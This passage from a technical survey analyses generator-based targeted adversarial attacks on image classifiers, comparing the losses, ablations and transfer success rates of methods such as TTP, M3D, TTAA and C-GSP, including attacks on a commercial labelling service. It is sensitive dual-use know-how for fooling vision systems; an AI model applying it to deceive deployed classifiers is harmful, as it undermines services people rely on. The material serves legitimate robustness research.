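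The attacker also makes an augmented copy $\tilde{x}$ of each ordinary picture by randomly rotating, cropping, flipping, recolouring or greying it, and passes this copy through the generator. The perturbed result must stay within ε of $\tilde{x}$. A second loss, $\mathcal{L}^{aug}$, compares the surrogate's output for this result with its output for the same window-screen photographs, which are not augmented.

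According to Naseer and colleagues, training on augmented pictures helps because a victim may transform target-class features differently from the surrogate as they pass from layer to layer, and the training produces features that are robust to such transformations. This explanation doesn't quite fit the order of operations, because the attacker rotates or crops the picture before the generator sees it, so the perturbation is never rotated or cropped. Iterative attacks that randomly resize the picture at each step do resize the perturbation too. A simpler explanation is that the augmented copies require the generator to succeed on a more varied set of pictures.

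The neighbourhood loss compares similarities within a batch. For real window screens $t_1, \dots, t_N$, the attacker computes the cosine similarity between the surrogate's outputs for every pair of them. For the perturbed pictures, the attacker does the same between each perturbed picture and each perturbed augmented copy:

$$S^t_{ij} = \cos\big(f(t_i), f(t_j)\big), \qquad S^s_{ij} = \cos\big(f(x'_i), f(\tilde{x}'_j)\big)$$

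A softmax turns each row of both tables into probabilities $\bar{S}$, and $\mathcal{L}^{sim}$ is the symmetric KL divergence between corresponding rows, summed over all rows. In the table for real photographs, every window screen is most similar to itself and somewhat less similar to the others. The loss therefore pushes each perturbed picture to be most similar to its own augmented copy, and about as similar to the other copies as real window screens are to one another. This probably has a weak effect, because cosines lie between −1 and 1, so after the softmax no entry in a row can be more than about seven times another.

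The generator minimises the plain sum of the three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_G = \mathcal{L} + \mathcal{L}^{aug} + \mathcal{L}^{sim}$$

### What one generator costs to train

Naseer and colleagues trained for 20 epochs, or full passes, over 50,000 ordinary pictures chosen at random from ImageNet's training set, with 1,300 training photographs of the target class. That is a million pictures, or two million with the augmented copies, each going forwards and backwards through both the generator and the surrogate. For a single target class, the two million pictures equal a little over one and a half passes over the full ImageNet training set.

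Covering all 1,000 classes would take about 1,560 such passes, roughly four times as many as for FDA's convolutional classifiers at one layer. Each new surrogate would need its own 1,000 generators. Naseer and colleagues trained generators for 100 target classes on only one surrogate, ResNet-50, and for ten classes on the others.

### Targeted transfer of the three generators

The main test attacked every ImageNet validation image outside the target class, or 49,950 images per target, at ε = 16. The ten target classes were the same as in the first FDA test. Each cell gives the targeted success rate. The VGG-19 here includes batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, and WideResNet-50 is a ResNet-50 with wider layers.

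| Surrogate → victim | GAP | CDA | TTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 71.7% | 73.6% | 81.6% |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-19 | 58.5% | 64.6% | 78.2% |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 47.9% | 54.3% | 68.7% |
| VGG-19 → ResNet-50 | 15.8% | 16.2% | 45.9% |
| VGG-19 → WideResNet-50 | 7.8% | 8.4% | 32.6% |
| Mean of all twelve pairs tested | 38.6% | 42.6% | 59.3% |

Even GAP, a 2017 method with a plain loss on the label, makes an unseen network predict the chosen class for more than half of all pictures when the surrogate is ResNet-50. Naseer and colleagues report that all three generators transfer far better than the iterative and feature-distribution attacks in their comparison.

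The three are practically equal on the surrogate itself. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, they get it to predict the target class for 96.8%, 96.3% and 97.0% of pictures, and with VGG-19 they all reach about 98%. TTP's advantage is therefore entirely in transfer, and an attacker who tuned a generator by its score on the surrogate would have no reason to prefer TTP.

TTP's advantage is largest when the surrogate is poor. VGG-19 was nearly useless as a surrogate for FDA and is weak for GAP and CDA, but TTP using VGG-19 reaches the target class on WideResNet-50 almost four times as often as CDA does. CDA's lead over GAP disappears on VGG-19 and is between 2 and 11 points on the other two surrogates. The difference in projection could explain this pattern as well as the difference in loss could.

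The ten target classes turn out to be fairly easy ones. For a broader test, Naseer and colleagues split ImageNet's classes into 100 groups of ten and drew one target from each group, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate:

| Victim | GAP | CDA | TTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 58.1% | 60.3% | 77.5% |
| VGG-19 | 47.9% | 53.4% | 69.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 54.7% | 57.7% | 75.7% |
| WideResNet-50 | 49.7% | 51.2% | 74.6% |

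On DenseNet-121, GAP and CDA each score more than 13 points lower than in the ten-class test, while TTP scores 4 points lower, so TTP's lead over CDA grows from 8 points to 17. The ten-class results, which later papers often repeat for comparison, therefore understate how much TTP improved on earlier generators.

Success also varies widely between single target classes. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, TTP got 95.2% of pictures labelled "lipstick" but only 49.6% labelled "rapeseed".

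### The ablation

Naseer and colleagues added TTP's parts one at a time, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a VGG-16 trained on stylised ImageNet as the victim. Stylised ImageNet consists of photographs repainted in the style of paintings, so that a network can't rely on texture. Attacks from ordinary networks transfer poorly to networks trained on it.

The symmetric KL loss alone gave more than double the targeted success of GAP and CDA. Smoothing raised it slightly, the augmented copy raised it much more, and the neighbourhood loss raised it further. After one epoch of training, the full method outperformed GAP and CDA trained for 20 epochs.

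A doubling on such a hard victim can amount to a few points, and results on ordinary victims may differ. Naseer and colleagues also report results for ten target classes on an ordinary VGG-16, with and without augmentation. Removing the augmented copy presumably removes the neighbourhood loss too, since that loss needs the copy.

| Target class | Without augmentation | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|
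| Grey owl | 56.5% | 56.7% |
| Parachute | 89.4% | 89.8% |
| Fire truck | 82.9% | 91.5% |
| Snowmobile | 41.3% | 70.4% |
| Hippopotamus | 43.9% | 94.9% |
| Mean of all ten classes | 63.5% | 78.8% |

The hippopotamus class alone accounts for a third of the average gain, and two classes gain nothing. Augmentation may help particular generators that would otherwise learn a pattern specific to ResNet-50, since making target features more robust in general would probably improve the classes more evenly. With only one training run per class, though, the uneven gains could also be due to chance.

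Without augmentation, TTP's 63.5% on VGG-16 is also close to the 64.6% that CDA reached on VGG-19 from the same surrogate. The full TTP scores almost equally on the two victims (78.8% and 78.2%). In Naseer and colleagues' tests, batch normalisation made victims easier to attack, so CDA would probably do somewhat worse on the VGG-16, which lacks it. Even so, much of TTP's lead over CDA on ordinary victims may come from the augmented copies, which neither GAP nor CDA used. The new loss may matter more for the stylised victim and the weaker surrogates. Training CDA with the same augmented copies would test this directly.

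### Paintings as training pictures

The ordinary training images are only there to be perturbed, so they don't have to resemble the images the attacker will use later. CDA's main purpose was to show this for untargeted attacks. One of its generators was trained on comics, with a network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays as the surrogate. At ε = 16, it still changed ResNet-50's label on 51.8% of ImageNet photographs, about twice the 25.8% that random noise changed.

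Naseer and colleagues trained TTP on paintings instead of ImageNet photographs and still tested it on photographs. Its average targeted success rate over the same twelve pairs of networks was 57.9%, against 59.3% for the version trained on photographs. Training on paintings gave slightly better transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 (84.8% against 81.6%) and slightly worse transfer from ResNet-50 to VGG-19 (73.1% against 78.2%).

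This test changed less than CDA's did, because the surrogate was still an ImageNet classifier and the target photographs still came from ImageNet. It shows that the attacker doesn't need to start from the victim's kind of pictures, but the attacker may still need a good description of the target class.

### A surrogate that never saw a class label

TTP's loss compares two outputs and needs no class score, so the surrogate doesn't have to be a classifier. Naseer and colleagues replaced the classifier with MoCo, a network trained on unlabelled photographs to produce similar features for two altered versions of the same photograph and dissimilar features for different photographs. GAP and CDA can't use such a network because it has no "window screen" output to raise.

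With MoCo as the surrogate, the loss applies the softmax to a vector of features. The outputs are positive and add up to one, but they aren't probabilities, and the symmetric KL divergence measures whether the same features are strong in both pictures. Unlike the version with an ordinary classifier as the surrogate, this version of TTP matches features, though only at the network's last layer.

The generators trained this way made ordinary ImageNet classifiers predict the chosen class more often than GAP and CDA did with a surrogate trained on labels. This is the stronger support for Naseer and colleagues' claim that targeted transfer doesn't require knowledge of class boundaries, because MoCo has none. Anything the generator learned about window screens came from the photographs and from features that weren't fitted to ImageNet's 1,000 labels.

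The experiment still relied indirectly on labels. Naseer and colleagues describe the 1,300 target photographs as unlabelled, but they took them from ImageNet's collection for the class, which someone had to sort first. The victims had also very likely trained on these photographs. An attacker without ImageNet would have to find photographs of window screens elsewhere, and those might differ in angle, lighting or background from the ones the victim learned from.

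## Which part of generator training produces the transfer

TTP differs from earlier generators in its loss, its smoothing filter and its augmented copies. Naseer and colleagues attribute most of the transfer to the loss, which makes the surrogate's output for a perturbed picture match its output for a real photograph of the target class. Their ablation can't confirm this, because it compared the new loss with GAP and CDA as complete methods, which also differ from TTP in other ways. A cleaner test would replace only TTP's loss with plain cross-entropy toward the target label. If imitating real photographs makes a generator transfer, success on unseen networks should then fall sharply.

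### Cross-entropy in place of TTP's losses

In *Logit Margin Matters*, Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) ran this test with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ten target classes. They trained one set of generators with ordinary cross-entropy and another with cross-entropy on logits divided by a temperature, T, of 5. Ordinary cross-entropy has T = 1. Neither loss uses photographs of the target class. The table shows targeted success rates, including those that Naseer and colleagues reported for TTP and CDA on the same test.

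| Training loss | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-152 | WideResNet-50 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | 64.6% | 73.6% | 70.3% | 69.3% | 69.4% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 1 | 70.4% | 79.0% | 76.2% | 78.2% | 76.0% |
| TTP's three losses | 78.2% | 81.6% | 80.6% | 78.3% | 79.7% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 5 | 86.7% | 90.6% | 90.3% | 93.2% | 90.2% |

Weng and colleagues report higher averages (80.2%, 83.1% and 92.0% for the last three rows) because they include ResNet-50, the surrogate, on which every loss reaches at least 97%. Without it, the gap between plain cross-entropy and TTP grows from 2.9 points to 3.7, which is still small. Dividing the logits by 5 (T = 5) gains 14 points over plain cross-entropy and beats TTP on every victim. It also beats TTP when the generators train on paintings, averaging 87.4% on the four victims compared with 77.5%.

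CDA's targeted loss is also cross-entropy, but CDA scores 6.6 points below the plain cross-entropy generators. About two-thirds of TTP's lead over CDA therefore seems to come from something other than the loss, although different groups trained the two sets of generators.

The test covers only convolutional victims, and two of the four are close relatives of the surrogate. The ten target classes are also the easy ones. CDA lost much more than TTP in the 100-class test, so plain cross-entropy might fall further behind TTP on harder classes. Nobody seems to have tried T = 5 there.

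### Why dividing the logits helps

With a temperature, the probability of the target class is

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

and the slope of the loss $-\log p_t$ with respect to the target logit is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_t)}{\partial z_t} = \frac{p_t - 1}{T}$$

Suppose the logit for "window screen" is larger than each of the other 999 logits by the same margin $m$. Then

$$1 - p_t = \frac{999\,e^{-m/T}}{1 + 999\,e^{-m/T}}$$

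At a margin of 20 and T = 1, $999\,e^{-20}$ and the size of the slope are both about 2 × 10⁻⁶. At T = 5 the exponent is −4, so $999\,e^{-4}$ is about 18 and $p_t$ is only 5%. The slope is then 0.95/5 = 0.19, about 90,000 times larger than at T = 1.

| Margin of the target logit | Size of slope, T = 1 | Size of slope, T = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.000002 | 0.19 |
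| 40 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.05 |

The absolute size of the slope probably matters little, because TTP trains its generator with the Adam optimiser, which rescales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient. A gradient five times smaller therefore moves the weights almost as far. The temperature matters because it changes how much each picture contributes to the update relative to the rest of its batch. At T = 1, a picture that already has a margin of 20 contributes almost nothing, so the generator learns only from pictures that still fail. At T = 5, that picture contributes nearly as much as one with a margin of zero, so the generator keeps strengthening the window-screen features in every picture. Weng and colleagues argue that a larger margin on the surrogate makes an image more likely to cross the decision boundaries of other networks.

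The temperature also changes the direction of the gradient. Let $\phi$ be the surrogate's last feature vector and $W_i$ the weights that turn it into the logit of class $i$. The gradient is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_t)}{\partial \phi} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_i p_i\,(W_t - W_i)$$

so the loss pushes the features away from each wrong class in proportion to its probability. Suppose "window shade" has a logit 10 higher than the other 998 wrong classes. At T = 1 it holds 96% of the probability that is not on the target, and the generator works almost entirely on telling screens from shades. At T = 5 its share is under 1%, and the generator moves the features toward screens and away from wrong classes in general. A fine distinction between two similar classes seems more likely to be peculiar to one network, though Weng and colleagues didn't test this. As T grows, the gradient approaches that of the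 raw-logit loss that Zhao, Liu and Larson used in iterative attacks.

TTP's loss is zero once the perturbed picture gets the same output as a real photograph, while cross-entropy at T = 5 pushes the margin well past that point. Generators trained with cross-entropy at T = 5 transfer better than TTP, which suggests that transfer doesn't come from imitating the outputs of real photographs. TTP's loss may also saturate as ordinary cross-entropy does, since ResNet-50 was trained on the target photographs and is probably almost certain about many of them. Dividing the logits by 5 in TTP's loss would show whether matching those outputs improves transfer when the loss doesn't saturate.

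GAP may be a counterexample to the saturation account. If its extra logarithm applies to each picture separately, it keeps the slope high for successful pictures, yet GAP averages only 64.2% on these four victims. But the low score could have other causes, because the logarithm doesn't change how the gradient divides among the wrong classes, and GAP scales its perturbations down instead of clipping them.

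### Surrogates that learn to disagree

Zhao, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks*, trace poor transfer to the use of a single fixed surrogate. Their method, M3D, rests on a bound on the victim's error, meaning how often it fails to output the target class. Whenever the victim fails to label a perturbed picture "window screen", either the surrogate fails as well or the two networks disagree. The victim's error is therefore at most the surrogate's error plus their rate of disagreement. The attacker can't measure that disagreement, but it can't exceed the largest disagreement between any two networks in the set $H$ of classifiers that do the task well:

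$$E(h_b, f_t) \;\le\; E(h_s, f_t) + \max_{h,h' \in H} E(h, h') + \Omega$$

Here $h_b$ is the victim, $h_s$ the surrogate, $f_t$ a rule that labels everything "window screen", and $\Omega$ a small term that accounts for estimating the errors from a finite sample. If the surrogate fails on 2% of pictures and no two good classifiers disagree on more than 10% of them, the victim fails on at most about 12%.

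M3D trains a generator to keep both terms small. It uses two surrogates with the same architecture, both starting from pretrained weights, and alternates between two updates.

1. The attacker holds the surrogates fixed and updates the generator to lower the cross-entropy toward the target class on both of them, plus the l1 distance between their outputs (the sum of the absolute differences).
2. The attacker holds the generator fixed and updates the surrogates to classify clean, labelled photographs correctly while moving their outputs for the perturbed pictures as far apart as possible.

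Because the surrogates have to stay accurate on clean photographs, M3D can do without the frozen surrogate that earlier generators needed.

The bound itself guarantees very little. An adversarially trained network also classifies photographs well, so it belongs in $H$, but it rarely accepts the perturbed pictures as window screens. The largest disagreement in $H$ is then close to 100%, and the bound allows the attack to fail completely. M3D doesn't compute this maximum either. It searches only among networks that training can reach from two pretrained copies of one architecture. The experiments are better evidence than the theorem. This ablation used ResNet-50 surrogates, and the mean covers the same four victims as before:

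| Surrogates during training | Mean of four victims | ResNet-50 trained on stylised ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| One, frozen | 77.6% | 24.2% |
| Two, trainable, no disagreement term | 80.4% | 31.5% |
| Two, trainable, with disagreement term | 93.6% | 65.4% |

The first row is a second measurement of plain cross-entropy with a frozen ResNet-50. Its result is about two points below TTP's 79.7%, closer than the 76.0% that Weng and colleagues got. On the stylised victim, plain cross-entropy reaches 24.2%, against 30.2% for TTP and 9.2% for CDA. Most of TTP's lead over CDA therefore appears without TTP's loss, even on the kind of victim where that loss had seemed most valuable.

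In M3D's ablation, adding a second trainable surrogate gains under 3 points, and the disagreement term gains 13 more. The term probably makes the perturbations less dependent on one set of weights, but it may also prevent saturation. When the surrogates move apart on the perturbed images, at least one becomes less sure of the target class, so the cross-entropy loss rises again. The ablation can't separate these two effects because M3D used cross-entropy at T = 1. A single frozen ResNet-50 at T = 5 reaches 90.2%, only 3.4 points below M3D.

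M3D's advantage over TTP is almost entirely in moving pictures into the target class, since the two methods move about equally many pictures out of their original class. M3D also did better on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial labelling service. Of the pictures aimed at "grey owl", 24% of M3D's and none of TTP's got an owl label. Of those aimed at "bulldog", 61% of M3D's and 25% of TTP's succeeded. The scoring was generous, since the label could appear anywhere among the ten returned, and "dog" counted for "bulldog".

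Training is slow. *S4ST* (2024), which proposes a competing attack, reports that in its tests M3D needed ten hours on an RTX 4090 graphics card to reach 60% targeted success for one class.

### A feature discriminator that keeps learning

The Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack (TTAA) trains the generator with TTP's symmetric KL loss on the outputs plus a loss on one intermediate feature map. *Towards Transferable Targeted Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) argues that matching outputs alone leaves too much of the original class in the image, while intermediate features transfer well but don't trigger the target label by themselves. *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2024) describes TTAA as a combination of TTP and FDA.

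The feature loss uses a feature discriminator, a small network of four convolutional layers that takes in the surrogate's feature map and outputs the probability that the map came from a real window-screen photograph. The discriminator and the generator train together. The discriminator learns to output 1 for real photographs and 0 for perturbed pictures, while the generator learns to perturb pictures so that the discriminator outputs 1.

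If the generator starts producing feature maps that score highly but don't resemble those of real photographs, TTAA's discriminator can learn to reject them. FDA lacks this safeguard because its auxiliary classifier stays fixed during the attack.

The third part of TTAA is random perturbation dropping, in which a random mask removes square patches from the perturbation during training. The remaining patches then have to move the image toward the target class on their own. Unlike TTP's augmentation, which changes the image before it enters the generator, dropping changes the perturbation itself.

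When trained on photographs, TTAA averaged 82.1% from ResNet-50 and 76.0% from VGG-19 over six unseen victims. TTP averaged 67.8% and 36.9% in the same tests. These figures cover only three target classes (great grey owl, goose and French bulldog). The layer for the feature loss was chosen in a sweep that used the same victims as the final test, which favours TTAA somewhat.

When the generators were trained on paintings with VGG-19 as the source model, TTAA's average fell to 42.5%, while TTP's barely changed (36.7%). From VGG-19 to DenseNet-121, TTAA dropped from 95.1% to 39.1%, below TTP's 42.5%. TTAA's adversarial training may explain the drop. When the generator perturbs paintings, the discriminator can tell them from window-screen photographs just because they are paintings. The generator then has to use part of its perturbation budget to make them look like photographs, which doesn't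 help it imitate the target class.

Wang, Yang and colleagues chart the ablation for three pairs of networks. The output loss alone did worst, adding the feature loss helped a lot, and adding dropping helped further. The ablation probably used paintings for training, because the chart's axis stops at 80% and the full method scores between 82% and 95% on those pairs when it trains on photographs. The results support a benefit from the intermediate features, but each part was added to the previous ones, and no version used the feature loss or dropping alone.

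### Changing the generator and keeping the loss

*Dynamic Generative Targeted Attacks with Pattern Injection* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) keeps all three of TTP's losses but redesigns the generator. An ordinary generator applies the same convolution weights to every picture. This one adds a weighted mixture of a few learned kernels to its fixed weights. An attention step computes the mixing weights from the picture, so the convolution weights vary between pictures.

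The other addition, pattern injection, borrows from style transfer. It normalises each channel $X$ of the generator's features by its mean and standard deviation, then gives the channel a new scale and shift:

$$\mathrm{AdaCN}(X) = \gamma_t\,\frac{X - \mu(X)}{\sigma(X)} + \beta_t$$

During training, $\gamma_t$ and $\beta_t$ come from photographs of the target class. The attacker keeps a running average of both, so the finished generator doesn't need the photographs.

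Feng and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. In a simplified problem with two Gaussian classes, they write the best perturbation for a picture $x$ as

$$\delta = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}}{2\lambda}\Big[A^{-1}\big(A(x-\mu_s)+\mu_t\big) - x\Big]$$

where $\mu_s$ and $\mu_t$ are the means of the source and target classes, $\Sigma$ holds the target class's variances, $A$ rescales the source class's spread to the target's, and λ depends on the budget. They read the inner term as restyling the picture into the target class. But multiplying out the bracket leaves $A^{-1}\mu_t - \mu_s$, and $x$ cancels. The best perturbation in this model is the same for every picture, so the argument supports neither restyling nor a generator that adapts to its input.

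The results come from the 1,000 competition images with eight target classes, and each cell averages six unseen victims:

| Surrogate | GAP | CDA | TTP | Dynamic generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 36.2% | 45.1% | 31.1% | 52.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 35.1% | 40.7% | 60.1% | 65.4% |
| VGG-16 | 4.8% | 7.6% | 22.5% | 25.8% |

With ResNet-152 and VGG-16 as surrogates, the new generator scores 3 to 5 points higher than TTP, a much smaller gain than TTP's over CDA. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, TTP does worse than both generators that use only the label. Matching the outputs of real photographs evidently doesn't help with every surrogate, though it's unclear why it fails with this one. The new generator uses the same losses as TTP and scores 22 points higher there.

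Feng and colleagues' main ablations vary the number of kernels and the number of target photographs. Using more than four kernels makes little difference. Neither ablation removes pattern injection, so the source of the 22 points remains unclear. For transfer from ResNet-152 to VGG-16, JPEG compression at quality 70 shrinks the dynamic generator's lead over TTP to 0.7 points (54.8% against 54.1%).

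### Augmentation, surrogate variety and target photographs

The evidence on augmentation depends on the loss. With TTP's KL loss, augmented copies raised the ten-class average on VGG-16 by 15 points. M3D trains without augmented copies, yet its plain cross-entropy baseline did as well as the one Weng and colleagues trained under TTP's settings (77.6% against 76.0%). Augmentation therefore doesn't look necessary for plain cross-entropy to transfer this well, but nobody seems to have trained cross-entropy generators with and without it in one study.

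The most consistent evidence is that training against varied surrogates improves transfer. Naseer and colleagues also trained TTP against four networks of one family at once, such as four VGGs of different depths. The table compares this ensemble training with M3D, which needs only one pretrained architecture. Each cell averages the results on four unseen victims, except in the ResNet row, which leaves out ResNet-152 because it belongs to the ensemble.

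| Surrogate family | TTP, one network | TTP, four networks | M3D, two copies of one network |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 37.9% | 60.5% | 74.6% |
| DenseNet | 60.4% | 82.8% | 91.9% |
| ResNet | 79.3% | 92.5% | 93.6% |

Both methods help most where the single surrogate is weak. TTP's ensemble gains more than 22 points on VGG and DenseNet without any change to the loss, which suggests that much of the poor transfer from weak surrogates comes from overfitting to one network. But M3D's two disagreeing copies don't fully replace several different networks. On a ResNet-50 with light adversarial training, the ResNet ensemble reached 14.2% and M3D only 7.8%, although M3D did better on the stylised network (65.4% against 57.8%).

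Target photographs appear to be optional when the surrogate is a classifier trained on the target class. M3D and cross-entropy at T = 5 have the two highest averages on the ten-class test from a single ResNet-50, and neither uses a separate set of target photographs. The surrogate already learned about window screens from photographs during its training. An attacker whose surrogate has no such class, as with MoCo, has to supply examples, though it is less clear how many. In the tests by Feng and colleagues, success kept rising up to 1,000 photographs, but the chart's axis runs only from 55% to 70%, so even 50 photographs gave most of the benefit.

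On the ordinary pictures, cross-entropy at T = 5 lost only 3 points when it trained on paintings, so *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* overstates the problem there when it lists the need for massive training data from the victim's own domain as a main limit of generators. The need for a separate generator per class is a more serious limit, and recent work has concentrated on it. *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) studies how to feed the target label into a shared generator, and *Breaking Dataset Boundaries* (2025) replaces the label with an example picture, so that training needs no data from the victim's dataset.

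## One generator for many target classes

An attacker using single-class generators needs 1,000 networks to target any ImageNet label, and another 1,000 for each new surrogate. In *Once a MAN*, Han, Dong and colleagues (2019) calculated that with GAP's design, each generator has 7.84 million weights and trains for 120,000 steps, so the full set has 7.84 billion weights and needs 120 million steps. They replaced the set with one class-conditional generator, the multi-target adversarial network (MAN), which takes the target class as input along with the image. MAN has 10.7 million weights and trains for 280,000 steps.

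MAN gets much less training per class than a single-class generator. At 32 pictures a step, it trains on about 9 million pictures spread over 1,000 target classes, or roughly 9,000 per class, while a single-class generator trains on 3.8 million pictures for one target. MAN can work only if much of what it learns for one class also helps with the others.

### All thousand classes in one network

MAN receives the target class as a one-hot vector, a list of 1,000 numbers with a 1 in the target class's place and 0 everywhere else. In the simpler of two versions, the generator copies this list to every position of the feature map it has computed from the picture, adding 1,000 channels, and a convolution mixes them with the original channels. In the other version, a small network turns the list into one weight between 0 and 1 for each channel of the feature map, and the generator multiplies each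 channel by its weight.

During training, each picture gets a random target class. The loss is the cross-entropy toward that class plus a penalty on the Euclidean size of the perturbation. For testing, Han and colleagues scaled every perturbation to the same Euclidean size, a root-mean-square change of 10 per pixel value, with no limit on any single value. The usual budget of ε = 16 allows a somewhat larger root-mean-square change.

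These are the targeted success rates for the simpler version, next to GAP generators that Han and colleagues trained for a single class:

| Surrogate → victim | GAP, one class | MAN, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 → VGG-19 | 70.8% | 66.8% |
| VGG-16 → ResNet-152 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| ResNet-152 → ResNet-101 | 73.5% | 55.4% |
| ResNet-152 → VGG-16 | 19.2% | 7.6% |

The columns aren't strictly comparable, because the two tests used different pictures and targets. The surrogate assigned the chosen label to 98% to 99% of MAN's perturbed pictures, so one generator can learn to target all 1,000 classes. The perturbations transferred between classifiers of the same family but rarely to another family.

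MAN's many target classes can't fully explain its poor transfer, because GAP learned only one class and also hardly transferred from VGG-16 to ResNet-152. Han and colleagues attribute this to the number of classes the victim model distinguishes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, MAN reached the target class on 90% of images when transferred from VGG-16 to a small ResNet.

In another CIFAR-10 test, with equal numbers of training steps, a ten-class generator outperformed single-class generators, reaching 67.7% against 58.7% when transferring from ResNet-32 to VGG-16. Han and colleagues conjecture that competition between the target labels makes the generator learn more general features. The ImageNet results suggest that any benefit from sharing disappears well before 1,000 classes.

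### C-GSP, step by step

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks*, compromised by using about 20 generators that each cover 50 classes. Their method, C-GSP, trains each generator as follows.

1. The attacker draws 32 ordinary pictures and, independently, 32 target classes from those the generator has to cover. The photograph of the viaduct may get "window screen" this time and "sea lion" the next.
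2. A small mapping network turns each class's one-hot vector into a list of learned numbers.
3. The generator's encoder shrinks the picture to a feature map. The attacker copies the learned numbers to every position of this map, as additional channels, so each patch of the picture carries the same information about the target.
4. The remaining layers process the combined map and enlarge it to an array $f$ of the picture's size. A smooth function then fits the array into the budget: $\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \tanh(f)$.
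5. The surrogate classifies the perturbed picture, and the attacker updates the generator to lower the cross-entropy toward the class from step 1.

With $F$ for the frozen surrogate, $\mathbb{1}_c$ for the one-hot vector of class $c$ and $W$ for the mapping network, training solves

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,c}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\Big(F\big(x + \varepsilon\tanh(G_\theta(x, W(\mathbb{1}_c)))\big),\, c\Big)\Big]$$

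This is the training problem of a single-class generator, except that the expectation is over target classes as well as images. C-GSP needs no images of the target classes.

The tanh function replaces the clipping in CDA. Its output lies between −1 and 1, so the perturbation can't exceed ε. A generator output of $f = 2$ changes the pixel value by 15.4, close to the limit of 16, but still passes back about 7% of the gradient that an output of zero would. Clipping would pass back no gradient beyond the limit. The advantage of tanh fades for extreme outputs, since at $f = 5$ its slope is below 0.02% of the slope at zero.

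### One shared generator against eight separate ones

Yang and colleagues compared a single C-GSP generator for eight target classes with eight CDA generators, one per class, on the 1,000 competition images at ε = 16. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, Inception-v4 assigned the target class to 66.9% of the C-GSP images and 57.6% of the CDA images.

C-GSP also blurs its perturbations with a small Gaussian filter, and it does so throughout training. CDA can apply the same kind of filter only after training, which the third column shows. Each cell is an average over the victims named:

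| Surrogate → victims | CDA | CDA, filtered after training | C-GSP, filtered during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 → six ordinary networks | 45.1% | 22.6% | 51.1% |
| Inception-v3 → three adversarially trained | 1.6% | 5.1% | 36.4% |
| ResNet-152 → six ordinary networks | 40.7% | 11.8% | 47.0% |
| ResNet-152 → three adversarially trained | 14.3% | 5.8% | 31.2% |

Filtering a finished perturbation removes fine detail that the attack relies on, which cuts its success rate on ordinary networks by half or more. C-GSP avoids this by filtering during training, as TTP does.

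The table doesn't show that a generator can be shared between classes without lowering its success rate. Yang and colleagues attribute their lead over CDA mainly to the tanh projection and the filter, both of which a single-class generator could also use. Feng and colleagues later reported 60.1% for eight TTP generators from ResNet-152 in the same kind of test, 13 points above the shared generator.

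A lead of a few points over another group's figures means little here, though, because groups can get very different results for the same method. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and the same victim models, Feng and colleagues got an average of 31.1% for TTP, while Yang and colleagues got 46.0%.

### Why success falls as classes are added

Yang and colleagues also varied the number of classes per generator. Attack success held up for a moderate number of classes and then declined as more were added. They attribute the decline to the limited capacity of one network, as does *Everywhere Attack*. A generator for 50 classes has to store 50 patterns, and ways of fitting them to any picture, in about as many weights as a single-class generator uses for one pattern.

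Less training per class may also matter. If a generator is trained on the same number of images however many classes it covers, each of 50 classes gets a fiftieth of them. Training the 50-class generator for longer would separate the two explanations, because it would fix too little training but not a lack of capacity.

The choice of classes that share a generator also matters. When Yang and colleagues grouped similar classes, the training loss converged worse and the perturbations transferred less well than with dissimilar classes. Similar classes such as "window screen" and "window shade" presumably have many features in common, but the loss for each penalises any probability on the other. The generator therefore has to learn two nearly identical patterns that differ in exactly the details that separate the classes for this surrogate, and changing a weight to improve one pattern is likely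 to disturb the other. This is a plausible reading of what Yang and colleagues call mutual influence between the classes, which they didn't examine further.

To spread similar classes over different generators, they use a determinantal point process, a way of drawing random subsets that favours variety. Each class $i$ is represented by $d_i$, the weights that the surrogate's last layer uses to compute that class's logit. The similarity of two classes is a Gaussian function of the distance between their weights:

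$$L_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert d_i - d_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad P(S) \propto \det(L_S)$$

Here $S$ is a possible group of classes and $L_S$ is the table of similarities within it. For a group of two with similarity $s$, the determinant is $1 - s^2$. This is 0.19 for a pair with similarity 0.9 and 0.99 for a pair with similarity 0.1, so the process is about five times as likely to draw the dissimilar pair. For larger groups, the determinant also shrinks toward zero whenever some classes nearly duplicate others.

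The attacker draws groups of 50 classes until all 1,000 classes have a generator. Later groups are drawn from fewer classes, and the last consists of whatever is left. Yang and colleagues compared varied groups with deliberately similar ones, not with random ones. A random group of 50 would already mix many unrelated classes, so the benefit over random grouping could be small.

With 20 such generators and Inception-v3 as the surrogate, C-GSP averaged a 29.1% success rate on the six ordinary victim models when each image had its own target, drawn from all 1,000 classes. The iterative attacks in that test stayed below 5%, though their success depends heavily on how an attacker runs them.

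The average for eight classes was 51.1%, 22 points higher than with full coverage. Putting 50 classes into one generator explains only part of that gap. The eight classes may also be easier targets than most, as the ten in TTP's main test were.

### Describing the class in words

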